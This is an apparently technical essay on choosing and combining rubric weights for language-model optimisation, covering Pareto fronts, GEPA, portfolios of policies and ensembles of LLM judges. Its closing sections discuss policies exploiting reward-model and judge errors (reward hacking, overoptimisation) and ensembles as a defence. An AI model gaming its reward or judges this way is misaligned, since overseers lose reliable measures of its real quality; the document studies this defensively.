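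Normalisation also does not turn return into regret once the policy has learned to follow the weights. In the running example, if such a policy receives weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, it writes A half the time and B half the time, so the batch averages 65 on both criteria. The policy's return minus that average is 15 at a weight of 0.8 and zero at 0.5. The adversary would therefore concentrate on 0.5, although the policy already writes the best available answer there.

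In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues report much higher returns at the two ends of the simplex than near its centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between the criteria. But the best available total is a convex function of the weights, so even a perfectly trained policy would often have its lowest returns near the centre. Given the comparison with fixed distributions, the adversary probably did find useful training weights, but low returns alone can't establish that. The form of normalisation made little difference in their experiments, where rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum gave similar fronts.

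The policy still trains on the raw rewards, so the influence of "80% harmless" depends on how widely the harmlessness reward model's scores vary.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also needed a reference point when they planned for the worst of several sampled weight vectors. One of their solutions subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(return) over all possible paths. This term smoothly approximates the best available return under each weighting, so the result is close to negative regret. In their tests, however, measuring returns against the average features from the training map worked better, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

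A regret-maximising adversary is hard to use with a language model mainly because nobody knows the best available total at each weighting. The separate corner runs suggested in the previous section would estimate it at the corners, and each would take about 9 GPU hours at BeaverTails scale. If those runs find the best policies, convexity gives an upper bound for the weights in between. They may not, since Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the separately trained MORLHF policies. The reference value for each weighting should therefore be the highest total that any policy has reached under it, whichever weights that policy trained on.

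## Keeping the Pareto front instead of fixing weights

Maximin and adversarial training both fix a compromise before anyone has compared the alternatives. A designer can instead keep every candidate that might be the right choice and decide among them after the search finishes.

Candidate x *dominates* candidate y if x scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The Pareto front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the running example, C scores 62 on both criteria, so it dominates D, which scores 60 for accuracy and 55 for clarity. A has the highest accuracy, B has the highest clarity, and C beats A on clarity and B on accuracy, so A, B and C form the front.

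Dominance depends only on which candidate scores higher on each criterion, so units and zero points don't matter. Scoring clarity out of 10, or adding 20 points to every clarity score, wouldn't change the front, though it could change a maximin choice. Counting the same criterion twice doesn't change the front either.

### Candidates that weighted sums miss

C is on the front, but no weighted sum ranks it first. On a graph with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other, the line from A to B passes through (65, 65), and C lies below it. C has an accuracy score of 62, so it would need a clarity score above 68 to be above the line and win under some weights. Candidates on the front that can win under some weights, such as A and B, are called *supported*, and the others, such as C, are called unsupported.

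A designer who collects the winners from searches at different weights will therefore never find C, however many weights they try. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain this limitation geometrically, and also explain why evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced results even when every point on the front is supported. Suppose accuracy can take any value a from 0 to 100, and the best clarity available with it is 100 − a²/100. Searches at accuracy weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 return accuracy scores of 0, 6, 13, 21, 33, 50, 75, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The last four results are identical, while those at 0.5 and 0.6 are 25 points apart.

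Other formulas can pick C. An *achievement scalarising function* measures how far each candidate falls short of a target on each criterion, and in its simplest form picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a target of 90 on both criteria and equal weights, C wins because its largest shortfall is 28 points, compared with 50 for A and B. C still wins if the weight on the accuracy shortfall is anywhere between 0.36 and 0.64. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares this kind of formula with weighted sums and two others on one convex and one concave front. Both fronts are known exactly, so differences in the results come from the formulas and not from the optimiser.

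### Dominance over a plausible set

Ordinary dominance does not use what the designer knows about the weights. A draft that is 30 points worse on accuracy stays on the front if it is one point better on formatting, even when nobody thinks formatting could matter that much.

The designer can bring in that knowledge by comparing totals instead of separate scores. Over a plausible set W, x dominates y if

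w·s(x) ≥ w·s(y) for every w in W, with a strict inequality for at least one w

If W is the full simplex, each corner puts all the weight on one criterion, so the definition reduces to ordinary dominance. If W is a smaller set with flat sides, comparing the totals at its corners is also enough.

| Plausible accuracy weights | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | A, B, C |
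| 0.45 to 0.8 | A, B |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | A |

C drops out once the lower limit reaches 0.44, where C ties with A. B drops out at 0.5, where it ties with A, because A beats it at every higher weight. A designer who knows only that accuracy matters at least as much as clarity can therefore choose A. Narrowing the set of weights never brings a candidate back, unless the remaining weights produce exact ties.

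An order of importance works the same way with more criteria. If each criterion matters at least as much as the next, x dominates y when none of its running averages, taken from the most important criterion down, is lower than y's and at least one is higher. For example, an essay with scores of 80, 60 and 50 has running averages of 80, 70 and 63.3, and an essay with scores of 70, 65 and 55 has running averages of 70, 67.5 and 63.3. The first essay dominates the second, although it scores lower on two of the three criteria.

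Park and Han's comparison of essays by students and models shows that dominance also depends on how finely the criteria are divided. Every model dominated the students on the three groups of criteria, but not on the 16 separate criteria, because the students led on creative content. The models would dominate again if the weights were limited to a small region around the original ones, because the students needed a far higher weight on creativity to catch up.

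A candidate can pass this test without scoring highest under any of the weightings considered. C remains when the weights range from 0.4 to 0.8, even though A or B beats it at every weight in that range. The designer can drop C too if they trust the weighted sum and will eventually settle on one weighting, but should keep it if they care about worst-case scores or want a balanced answer.

### How a Pareto archive works

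A search can keep a Pareto front as it goes, in what is called an *archive*. Each round has five steps:

1. The judge scores a new candidate on every criterion.
2. The program compares its score vector with those already in the archive.
3. If an archive member dominates or equals the new candidate, the program rejects it. Otherwise, the program adds it and removes any members that it dominates.
4. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
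5. A language model or a random edit changes the parent to produce the next candidate.

Suppose the archive starts with D. When C arrives, it replaces D. A and B arrive next and both stay. A later draft that scores 60 on both criteria doesn't get in, because C dominates it.

In "Testing whether a search result survives a change of weights", a search that kept only the two candidates with the highest totals at the nominal weights discarded B and could not recover it. An archive would have kept B. For any nonnegative weights, some archive member has a total at least as high as that of every candidate scored so far, because the program removes a candidate only when another scores at least as high on every criterion. The designer can therefore re-score the archive alone and get the same best total as from the full history. Re-scoring doesn't show what the search would have found if it had spent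 more rounds on descendants of B. That depends on how the program chooses parents.

### GEPA and optimize_anything

A Pareto front can use scores on individual examples instead of scores on criteria. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for improving the prompts in a language-model system that does this, giving each prompt one score per example on a set kept aside for comparing prompts. A prompt that solves an example no other prompt solves may remain a candidate even if its average score is poor.

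To choose a parent, GEPA collects the prompts that score best on at least one example and removes any that another prompt in the group dominates across the examples. It then draws a parent with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best. A language model reads the parent's outputs and feedback on a small batch of other examples and rewrites one of the prompts. If the average score on the batch improves, GEPA scores the new version on all the comparison examples and adds it to the pool. It finally returns the candidate with the highest average.

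This variety helps the search avoid getting stuck, but it doesn't protect against wrong rubric weights, because the weights are applied before GEPA compares the prompts' scores. Suppose each example is scored with the running example's weighted sum, at the nominal accuracy weight of 0.6. One prompt always produces answers like A and another always produces answers like B. The first scores 70 on every example and the second scores 60, so GEPA would never select the second as a parent. At an accuracy weight of 0.4, the second prompt would be better on every example.

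*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to programs, agent designs and other text, and its Pareto front can be built from examples, separate metrics or both. With accuracy and clarity as separate metrics, both of those prompts would stay. But the search still chooses parents by counting the objectives on which each undominated candidate is best. A is best on accuracy and B on clarity, so each has a probability of one half. C is best on neither, so it can't become a parent, even though nothing dominates it. If a balanced draft like C is the best starting point for reaching an excellent answer, the search won't start from it. Drawing uniformly from the front would give C a one-in-three chance.

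The problem is less severe when the front also covers many examples, since a balanced prompt may score best on some of them. Yes-or-no items also help, but for a less sensible reason. If A, B and C all pass an additional item, they tie for best on it, and C's chance rises from zero to one in five.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues suggests that separate scores help a search. On a dataset of facility support requests, they compared a search given a score for each aspect of the output with one given only the total. The search with separate scores reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 attempts instead of about 600, and its final test score was 86.3 instead of 82.5. The language model that proposed changes could read the separate scores, so some or all of the gain may come from better diagnosis of faults rather than from keeping the Pareto front.

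Adding unrelated objectives can also worsen results. In a test of packing circles into a square, a search for one number of circles scored 2.636. Sharing a front among seven different numbers of circles lowered the score to 2.631, and sharing it among eleven lowered it to 2.597. Sharing helped with code for graphics processors, where a technique that speeds up one operation often speeds up others. A rubric's criteria usually apply to the same piece of writing, so improvements may transfer, but adding more objectives may not always help.

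### EvoRank and MAGE

In *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026), a language model rewrites programs that rank hotels in search results. The system keeps an archive of these programs and compares them on three real criteria: relevance, bookings and revenue. It uses a single combined score only to break ties. Patel and Patel ran the system three times, for 50 rounds and about ten dollars per run, and tested the selected programs on about 60,000 hotel searches that the system had not used. Higher is better in every column.

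| Program | Relevance | Bookings | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.4222 | 0.4443 | 0.4105 |
| Tuned standard method | 0.4296 | 0.4527 | 0.4231 |
| Run 0 | 0.4316 | 0.4545 | 0.4257 |
| Run 1 | 0.4322 | 0.4553 | 0.4215 |
| Run 2 | 0.4352 | 0.4582 | 0.4239 |

All three results dominate the starting program. Runs 0 and 2 also dominate the tuned standard method, but run 1 earns less revenue than that method. Only runs 0 and 2 are therefore on the front among the five programs, which narrows the choice to those two. Run 0 has the higher weighted sum only if revenue gets about two thirds of the weight or more, and a manager could decide whether it should.

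The revenue figures are too uncertain to settle even that. Run 2's revenue advantage over the standard method is 0.0008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0034 to 0.0047. Patel and Patel therefore claim better relevance and bookings at matching revenue for their best run, which is weaker than claiming dominance on all three criteria. The 0.0018 difference between runs 0 and 2 is also small compared with that interval.

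*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) examines how many new candidates a front needs in each round. The method adds several components to GEPA, including a front over accuracy, prompt length and safety. On 50 hard arithmetic problems, with only the front added, proposing three prompts per round gave an average accuracy of 39.3% (standard deviation 4.7 points, five runs). Proposing five gave 55.6% (standard deviation 17.5 points, three runs).

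Singh's headline gain of 21.6 points compares the larger pool with GEPA, which scored 34.0%. Increasing the pool from three to five gained 16.3 points, about 1.6 times the standard error. The searches with five prompts per round also tried more prompts in total, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the front itself needs five. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for a threshold, though a front plausibly does little when each round offers almost no variety. All these results are below the 62.4% that the original prompt scored before optimisation. Singh attributes this to the optimised prompts overfitting the small training set of 30 problems.

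### Why fronts grow with the number of criteria

A front is useful only if it leaves out most of the candidates. With many criteria it may leave out almost none.

Suppose that 100 candidates have independent scores on two criteria, with no ties. Sort them from the highest accuracy to the lowest. The candidate in place k is on the front only if its clarity is higher than that of all k − 1 candidates before it. Since any of the first k candidates is equally likely to have the highest clarity, the probability is 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore

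1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.2

The argument extends to three criteria. After sorting by the first, the candidate in place k is on the full front only if it is on the front of the first k candidates for the other two criteria. That smaller front has an expected size of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so the candidate's probability of being on it is this sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for all 100 places gives an expected front size of 14.3. Repeating the step gives the expected sizes for rubrics with more criteria.

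| Number of criteria | Expected front among 100 candidates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With 20 criteria, the chance that the front excludes any of the 100 candidates is below 1%. An archive for such a rubric would accept nearly every draft, good or bad, so it would no longer guide the search.

Real criteria are rarely independent. Positive correlation makes the front smaller, and if all the criteria rank the candidates in the same order, only one candidate remains on it. Negative correlation makes the front larger, and search tends to leave candidates whose strengths conflict (see "Testing whether a search result survives a change of weights"). Yes-or-no items allow ties, which make dominance easier, because a candidate dominates another if it passes everything the other passes and at least one more item. Even so, with 20 items that each have an independent 50%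 pass rate, about 82 of 100 candidates would be undominated.

When a rubric has dozens of items, the designer has to reduce the number of comparisons. Grouping the items into three or four broad criteria makes the front manageable, but the scores within each group then need weights. Those weights may be easier to defend, since trading one formatting item for another is less contentious than trading formatting for accuracy. The designer can also make an essential item a requirement for every archive member, which removes it from the comparison.

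Limiting the weights to a plausible set can shrink the front without grouping items. Suppose that each item's points could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the number in the rubric. Candidate x is certain to score at least as high as y if, using the rubric's numbers, the points it gains over y on some items are at least three times the points it loses on others, because ½ × 3 = 1½ × 1. For example, suppose a rubric has 20 yes-or-no items worth equal points, and one draft passes six items its rival fails but fails two that its rival passes. The first draft dominates its rival over this set, although neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense.

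Another common approach is *decomposition*, which replaces the front with a list of single-number problems, each with its own weights or target, and keeps the best candidate for each. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that researchers often cite decomposition as the answer when the number of objectives grows, and examine the consequences of using it instead of dominance. Decomposition lets a rubric designer decide how many candidates to keep, but the designer must then choose which weightings to include. If every problem uses a weighted sum, none of them will select candidates like C.

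### Noisy scores

Judge noise makes a front less reliable because a single lucky score can keep a bad candidate on it. C leads D by 2 points on accuracy and 7 on clarity. If the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, D will appear to beat C on at least one criterion 35% of the time, and so stay on the front. Averaging four scores for each candidate reduces this to 17%. Adding criteria gives every candidate more chances of a lucky score. An archive can then keep that candidate for the rest of the search if no later one scores higher.

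Patel and Patel had this problem in an earlier experiment, in which the language model could change only the formula for training the ranking model. The new formulas seemed to improve steadily on the small dataset used to select them, but relevance on new searches rose by only 0.0004 to 0.0014. The effect of any one component was at most 0.008, while the selection scores had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, so which formula scored highest depended mostly on luck. Scoring on 6,000 searches instead of 1,600 halved the noise and tripled the improvement on new searches.

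They now recommend building one promising candidate by hand before any search starts, and going ahead with the search only if the candidate's improvement exceeds the noise by a set margin. In the successful experiment, that margin was 2.5 times the noise. The check takes little effort and also suits rubrics, provided the designer applies it to each criterion as well as to the total.

If the candidates already exist, the designer can use the judge's time more efficiently. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as an option in a *bandit* problem, where the true average scores are unknown and each trial gives a noisy result. After every round, the method estimates how clearly each prompt is on or off the front, stops testing the clear cases, and gives more trials to the close ones. For a prompt that appears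 to be off the front, the estimate uses its gap, which is the smallest lead that another prompt has over it on any criterion. In the running example, D's gap is 2 points because C leads it by only 2 on accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested 100 prompts for summarising news articles, scoring the summaries for overlap with a reference text and for brevity. With an average of 8 or 10 trials per prompt, the adaptive methods recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume (the area of the score plane that the front covers), while testing every prompt equally often recovered about 80–85%. With only three trials per prompt, the simplest adaptive method did no better than equal testing on one of the datasets, apparently because there was too little information to identify the close cases. A version that also learned from the similarity between prompts did better.

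### Where the weights come back

Comparing options by ordinary Pareto dominance requires no weights, but other parts of the search contain the same judgements about relative importance in a different form.

The list of criteria is one of them. Leaving a quality out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Adding concision to the running example could put D back on the front if D were the most concise draft, however little anyone cared about concision. So the designer has to decide whether a minor quality can keep a candidate on the front, rather than how much that quality should count.

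The parent-selection rule determines which candidates the search develops most. If a designer splits clarity into structure, wording and layout, and B is best on all three, the front stays the same. But under the counting rule in optimize_anything, B's chance of becoming a parent rises from 50% to 75%, so over many rounds the search will produce more and better descendants of B. Writing more items about a quality therefore increases its influence, as it would in a weighted sum. GEPA's admission test also uses a combined score, since it accepts a new prompt only if its average score on a batch of examples improves.

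Someone has to choose one candidate from the front unless the system can use them all. GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score, an average that weights all examples equally. If the scores are rubric totals, the average also depends on the rubric's nominal weights.

A Pareto front lets people see the alternatives before they decide. A designer may not know whether accuracy deserves a weight of 0.45 or 0.55, but be quite sure which of two drafts to publish. This helps only if there are few enough candidates to read and the search has produced good ones of each kind.

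### Making the final pick

The table compares several ways to choose from the running example's front.

| Rule | What the designer must supply | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total at the nominal weights | An exact weighting | A |
| Largest share of the plausible weights won | A plausible set and a distribution over it | A |
| Highest worst-case score | A plausible set and a meaningful zero for each score | C |
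| Smallest largest shortfall from 90 on both criteria | A target and the relative cost of missing it | C |
| Highest product of the two scores | A meaningful zero for each score | C |
| Highest accuracy with clarity of at least 40 | A minimum clarity score | A |
| Highest accuracy with clarity of at least 45 | A minimum clarity score | C |

The product of the scores is a simple *desirability function*. These functions, which Frommann includes in his comparison, convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 and usually multiply the results. Multiplying rewards balance, because a very low score on one criterion pulls down the whole result.

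Minimum scores are easy to explain and suit requirements such as safety, but the choice can change abruptly, as it does here when the minimum rises from 40 to 45. Judge noise makes this worse, since a candidate just above the minimum may really be below it. Li and colleagues tested a method for finding the prompt with the best summaries among those that met a brevity requirement. With enough trials, it recovered more than 80% of the best possible score in one test and more than 90% in another, compared with 20% to 50% for testing all prompts equally. Their measure allowed a prompt to miss the requirement by up to 10% and gave zero to any that missed it by more, so the gap mainly reflects how often equal testing picked a prompt that was too wordy.

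A designer can also show people the candidates and use their choices to learn about the weights. If an editor prefers A to B and judges by a weighted sum, the editor's accuracy weight must be at least 0.5. A then scores at least as high as every other candidate under all the weights that remain plausible, so the designer can choose A without asking more questions.

The editor might instead prefer C to both A and B. Preferring C to A requires an accuracy weight of at most 0.44, and preferring C to B requires one of at least 0.56, so no weighted sum fits both choices. A designer who had started by asking for weights would have missed this conflict. Either the editor made a mistake, the scores leave something out, or the editor values balance in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

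### Small portfolios of policies

When users have different priorities, there may be no need to choose only one candidate. A provider could offer several trained policies and let each user have the one that suits them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small *portfolio* that contains a nearly optimal policy for every weighting. If V(w) is the best available total under weights w, the portfolio must contain, for each w, a policy π with

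w·s(π) ≥ (1 − ε)V(w) − δ

where ε limits the proportional loss and δ allows a further fixed loss. Kim and colleagues also allow a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which this version leaves out. In the running example, A and B together satisfy the condition with no loss at all.

Their method, PALM, starts with a grid of possible weights but doesn't train a policy for each one. It uses the convexity of V to find an upper limit on what a new policy could achieve, and trains one only if the existing policies fall too far below that limit. In the running example, a search with all the weight on clarity finds B, and a search with all the weight on accuracy finds A. Each scores 90 under the weights used to find it, so convexity implies that V is at most 90 at equal weights. A and B score only 65 there, so PALM runs a third search, which confirms that 65 is the best total. At an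 accuracy weight of 0.25, V can now be at most 77.5, halfway between 90 and 65. B already scores 77.5, so PALM doesn't need to search there. The same reasoning covers every other weight, so three searches prove that A and B suffice. Finally, PALM removes any policies that the portfolio doesn't need.

Kim and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The table gives the largest portfolio they report for each. The third column shows how many weightings the method would otherwise have had to optimise.

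| Task | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safe answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

At the same portfolio size, PALM's worst loss was generally smaller than that of policies trained at evenly spaced or random weights, with a few exceptions for small portfolios. PALM trained more policies to build its portfolio, so this comparison favours it if training uses most of the resources. A version of PALM that started from an evenly spaced grid and used a similar number of training runs generally did worse than the full method, which suggests the extra runs do not explain the whole advantage.

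The results are much better than the theory guarantees. For two rewards, the theory guarantees a proportional loss of at most 20%, plus a small fixed loss, with at most about 560 policies, and this limit grows very quickly with more rewards. Small portfolios were enough because many weightings led to similar behaviour. In the safety task, equal weights gave almost the same answer to a question about killing rabbits for fun as putting all the weight on one reward. PALM instead chose weights of 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a visibly different answer.

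HelpSteer has 19 rewards. Kim and colleagues built the portfolios on four that had little overlap, then tested them on weightings of all 19 and found that the worst loss increased only moderately. This is encouraging for long rubrics whose items largely repeat each other, but less so if one item, such as a safety requirement, behaves differently from the rest, because a portfolio built without that item may contain no policy that does well on it.

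Choosing from a portfolio still requires a judgement about priorities. But Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like how a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 behaves. Seeing how five models behave is a better test of that preference than looking at the weights. However, the portfolio covers only priorities that a weighted sum can express. A user who wants every answer to be balanced would choose C, but the portfolio would include only A and B.

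## Ensembles of rubrics

A *rubric ensemble* applies several rubrics or weightings to the same candidates and combines the results by a stated rule. Its members can differ in their weights, criteria or judges. Several weightings of the same criteria reflect doubt about the trade-offs, while several sets of criteria guard against one author leaving something out. Having several judges apply one rubric can reduce scoring errors. These ensembles don't substitute for each other. For example, ten judges who all give accuracy a weight of 0.6 will estimate the total under that weight more precisely, but they won't correct the error if the weight should be 0.4.

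### Averaging several weightings

Suppose that an ensemble has m weightings, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᵐ⁾, and gives them shares p₁ to pₘ that add up to 1. A candidate with score vector s then has the average total

p₁(w⁽¹⁾·s) + … + pₘ(w⁽ᵐ⁾·s)

The score on each criterion appears in every member's total, multiplied by that member's weight for the criterion. Collecting these terms gives the score multiplied by the average weight, so the average total equals

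(p₁w⁽¹⁾ + … + pₘw⁽ᵐ⁾)·s

The entries of the vector in brackets are nonnegative and add up to 1, so it is an ordinary weight vector. Averaging the totals from any number of weightings is therefore the same as using one weighted sum with the average weights.

In the running example, averaging uniformly over accuracy weights from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore reproduces the nominal totals, and A wins with 70 points. An ensemble of a thousand weightings would add no caution. Averaging still reduces random error when one person states the weights several times.

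The identity also covers rubrics with different criteria, provided that a criterion shared by two rubrics gets the same score in both. Each rubric gives zero weight to any criterion it leaves out. If one rubric has weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and another has 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for concision, their average is a single rubric with weights of 0.55 for accuracy, 0.2 for clarity and 0.25 for concision.

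Some programs standardise each member's totals before averaging them. Within one batch of candidates, this divides each member's weights by the standard deviation of its totals, so the result is still a weighted sum. For the four candidates in the running example, the standard deviation is 4.8 at an accuracy weight of 0.4 and 10.9 at 0.8. Standardising would therefore lower the average accuracy weight of an ensemble of those two weightings from 0.6 to 0.52, a value nobody chose, though A still wins.

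### Rules that can change the choice

To get a different kind of answer, the designer has to combine the totals using a rule other than averaging. The table applies several rules to the running example, with every accuracy weight from 0.4 to 0.8 equally likely.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 70 | 60 | 62 | 58 | A |
| Minimum total | 60 | 50 | 62 | 57 | C |
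| Total exceeded under 95% of weightings | 61 | 51 | 62 | 57.1 | C |
| Total exceeded under 75% of weightings | 65 | 55 | 62 | 57.5 | A |
| Share of first-place votes | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | A |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 58.5 | 48.5 | 62 | 56.8 | C |

(C has the same total under every weighting, so the two quantile rows give that total.)

The minimum is the maximin objective from "Choosing for the worst case over a set of plausible weights". A low quantile is less cautious because it ignores the worst few weightings, however bad they are. A and C tie at the 10% quantile, and A wins at every higher quantile.

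A vote counts only which candidate each weighting ranks first, so C can't win. Votes also ignore margins. Suppose three panel members give accuracy weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.8. B wins the vote by two to one, although the average weight of about 0.57 ranks A first. B scores 5 points more than A under each majority member's weighting, but 30 points less under the third member's.

A penalty for disagreement subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of a candidate's totals across the weightings. High totals can increase this penalty as well as low ones. With a penalty of 2.5 standard deviations instead of 2, D would score 56.6 and A 55.6, even though A has the higher total at every weight in the plausible set. The minimum, the quantiles and the mean can never rank D above A in such a case, so a designer who wants caution should usually prefer a minimum or a low quantile.

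If each member of a panel writes a rubric, taking each draft's minimum total across the rubrics protects every member's priorities and excludes combinations of weights that no member proposed. But if one rubric is stricter and gives most drafts about 50 points while the others give about 80, the strict rubric will almost always supply the minimum, and the others will have little effect. Using each draft's regret under each rubric instead removes this difference in score level, although rubrics whose totals vary more will still tend to produce the largest regrets.

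### Ensembles with different criteria

In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a language model writes a rubric from the viewpoint of each of several roles. The same model then judges each criterion, and the rubrics are pooled into one score. The aim is to cover qualities that a rubric written from one viewpoint would miss. If the pooling is a weighted average, the pooled rubrics amount to one longer rubric, which can cover more qualities but is no more cautious. A quality that many roles mention will also gain weight, whether or not it matters more.

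Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave each of ten judges a rubric for a single quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and used the judges' scores to predict preference scores for 2,000 answers. The best single judge explained 35% of the variance in preference scores, the mean of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network trained to combine them explained 58%. Because the judges measured different qualities, the mean's advantage over the best judge mostly shows that ten criteria predict preferences better than one.

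The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 personas, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, so they don't show how well the method predicts human preferences. A fitted combination also reflects the priorities behind the scores it is fitted to. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, and Sprejer and colleagues warn against overlooking harmlessness for that reason.

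Neither study fully tests an ensemble of independently written rubrics. In a full test, several people or models would write complete rubrics for the same task without seeing each other's, and researchers would then compare a search guided by the ensemble with searches guided by each rubric alone. No such experiment seems to have been published. The best available evidence comes from ensembles of judges and reward models, where the main problem is that members make the same mistakes.

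### How shared errors limit the gain

Suppose that each of M members estimates a candidate's quality with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M². There are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

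Adding members shrinks only the second term. However many there are, the variance never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive. Another way to express this is the *effective number* of members, which is the number of independent members that would produce the same variance:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 3 members | 9 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
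| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

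The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli identified the best judge with the same human labels used for the test, which a designer usually can't do in advance. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

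Agreement between members is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is specific to the judge. If these parts are independent, the average error of M judges has variance var(c) + var(u)/M, while their expected disagreement is var(u)(M − 1)/M, which does not depend on c. They also prove that identifying the shared part requires evidence beyond the judges' scores, because adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

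A long search makes the shared part of the judges' errors more damaging, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours those with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the judges have no constant bias, the winner's expected overstatement among K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average error. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and correlate at 0.4. With 16 candidates, the limit is 11.8 points for one judge and 8.0 for nine. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for nine judges rises to 12.7, which is higher than for one judge with 16 candidates.

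In their own test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than using a single judge. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges based on their errors all gave results statistically indistinguishable from the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on average, so the test had little power to detect differences between these rules.

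These results also show why using several weightings does not reduce the effect of a judge's errors, since all the weightings use the same scores. If errors in the accuracy and clarity scores are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals at accuracy weights of 0.4 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.74. Averaging the two totals gives the nominal total, with the same error as before.

### From reward models to panels of judges

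The use of ensembles to train language models began with *reward models*, networks trained on human preferences to give an answer a single score. A policy trained against one reward model can learn to exploit its errors, so its reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles as a defence against this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Later work credits such ensembles with often reducing the problem, whether they average the members' scores, take the minimum or subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

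Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models but did not eliminate the exploitation. Ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random starting points generalised better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Even then, some faults survived because every member made similar errors. Researchers have continued to look for diversity that takes less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles whose members share most of one network, and cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small added layers worked better than giving it only its own final layer.

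With rubrics, the corresponding step is to have several language models judge the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework, can combine their verdicts by majority vote or weighted vote, or it can pass a criterion only if all the judges pass it, or if any one does. The choice matters a lot for a safety criterion. If three judges each wrongly pass 10% of unsafe answers, and their errors are independent, the ensemble wrongly passes 2.8% under a majority vote, 0.1% if all must pass the answer and 27% if one is enough. Correlated errors bring all three figures closer to 10%.

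Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested two-judge panels during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* and evaluated it on HealthBench. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge, the policy scored 0.338, and with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite it scored 0.296. Averaging the two judges gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone.

Ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed improved the results. If the ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for its group, so the answer has no direct effect on training. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. A second mechanism uses the probability that a judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5 and weights the judge's average rating by 1/(1 + variance). A judge certain of a 4 has weight 1, while one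 evenly split between 2 and 4 has weight 0.5, so their combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted 3.5. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, both mechanisms together reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the better of the two judges alone.

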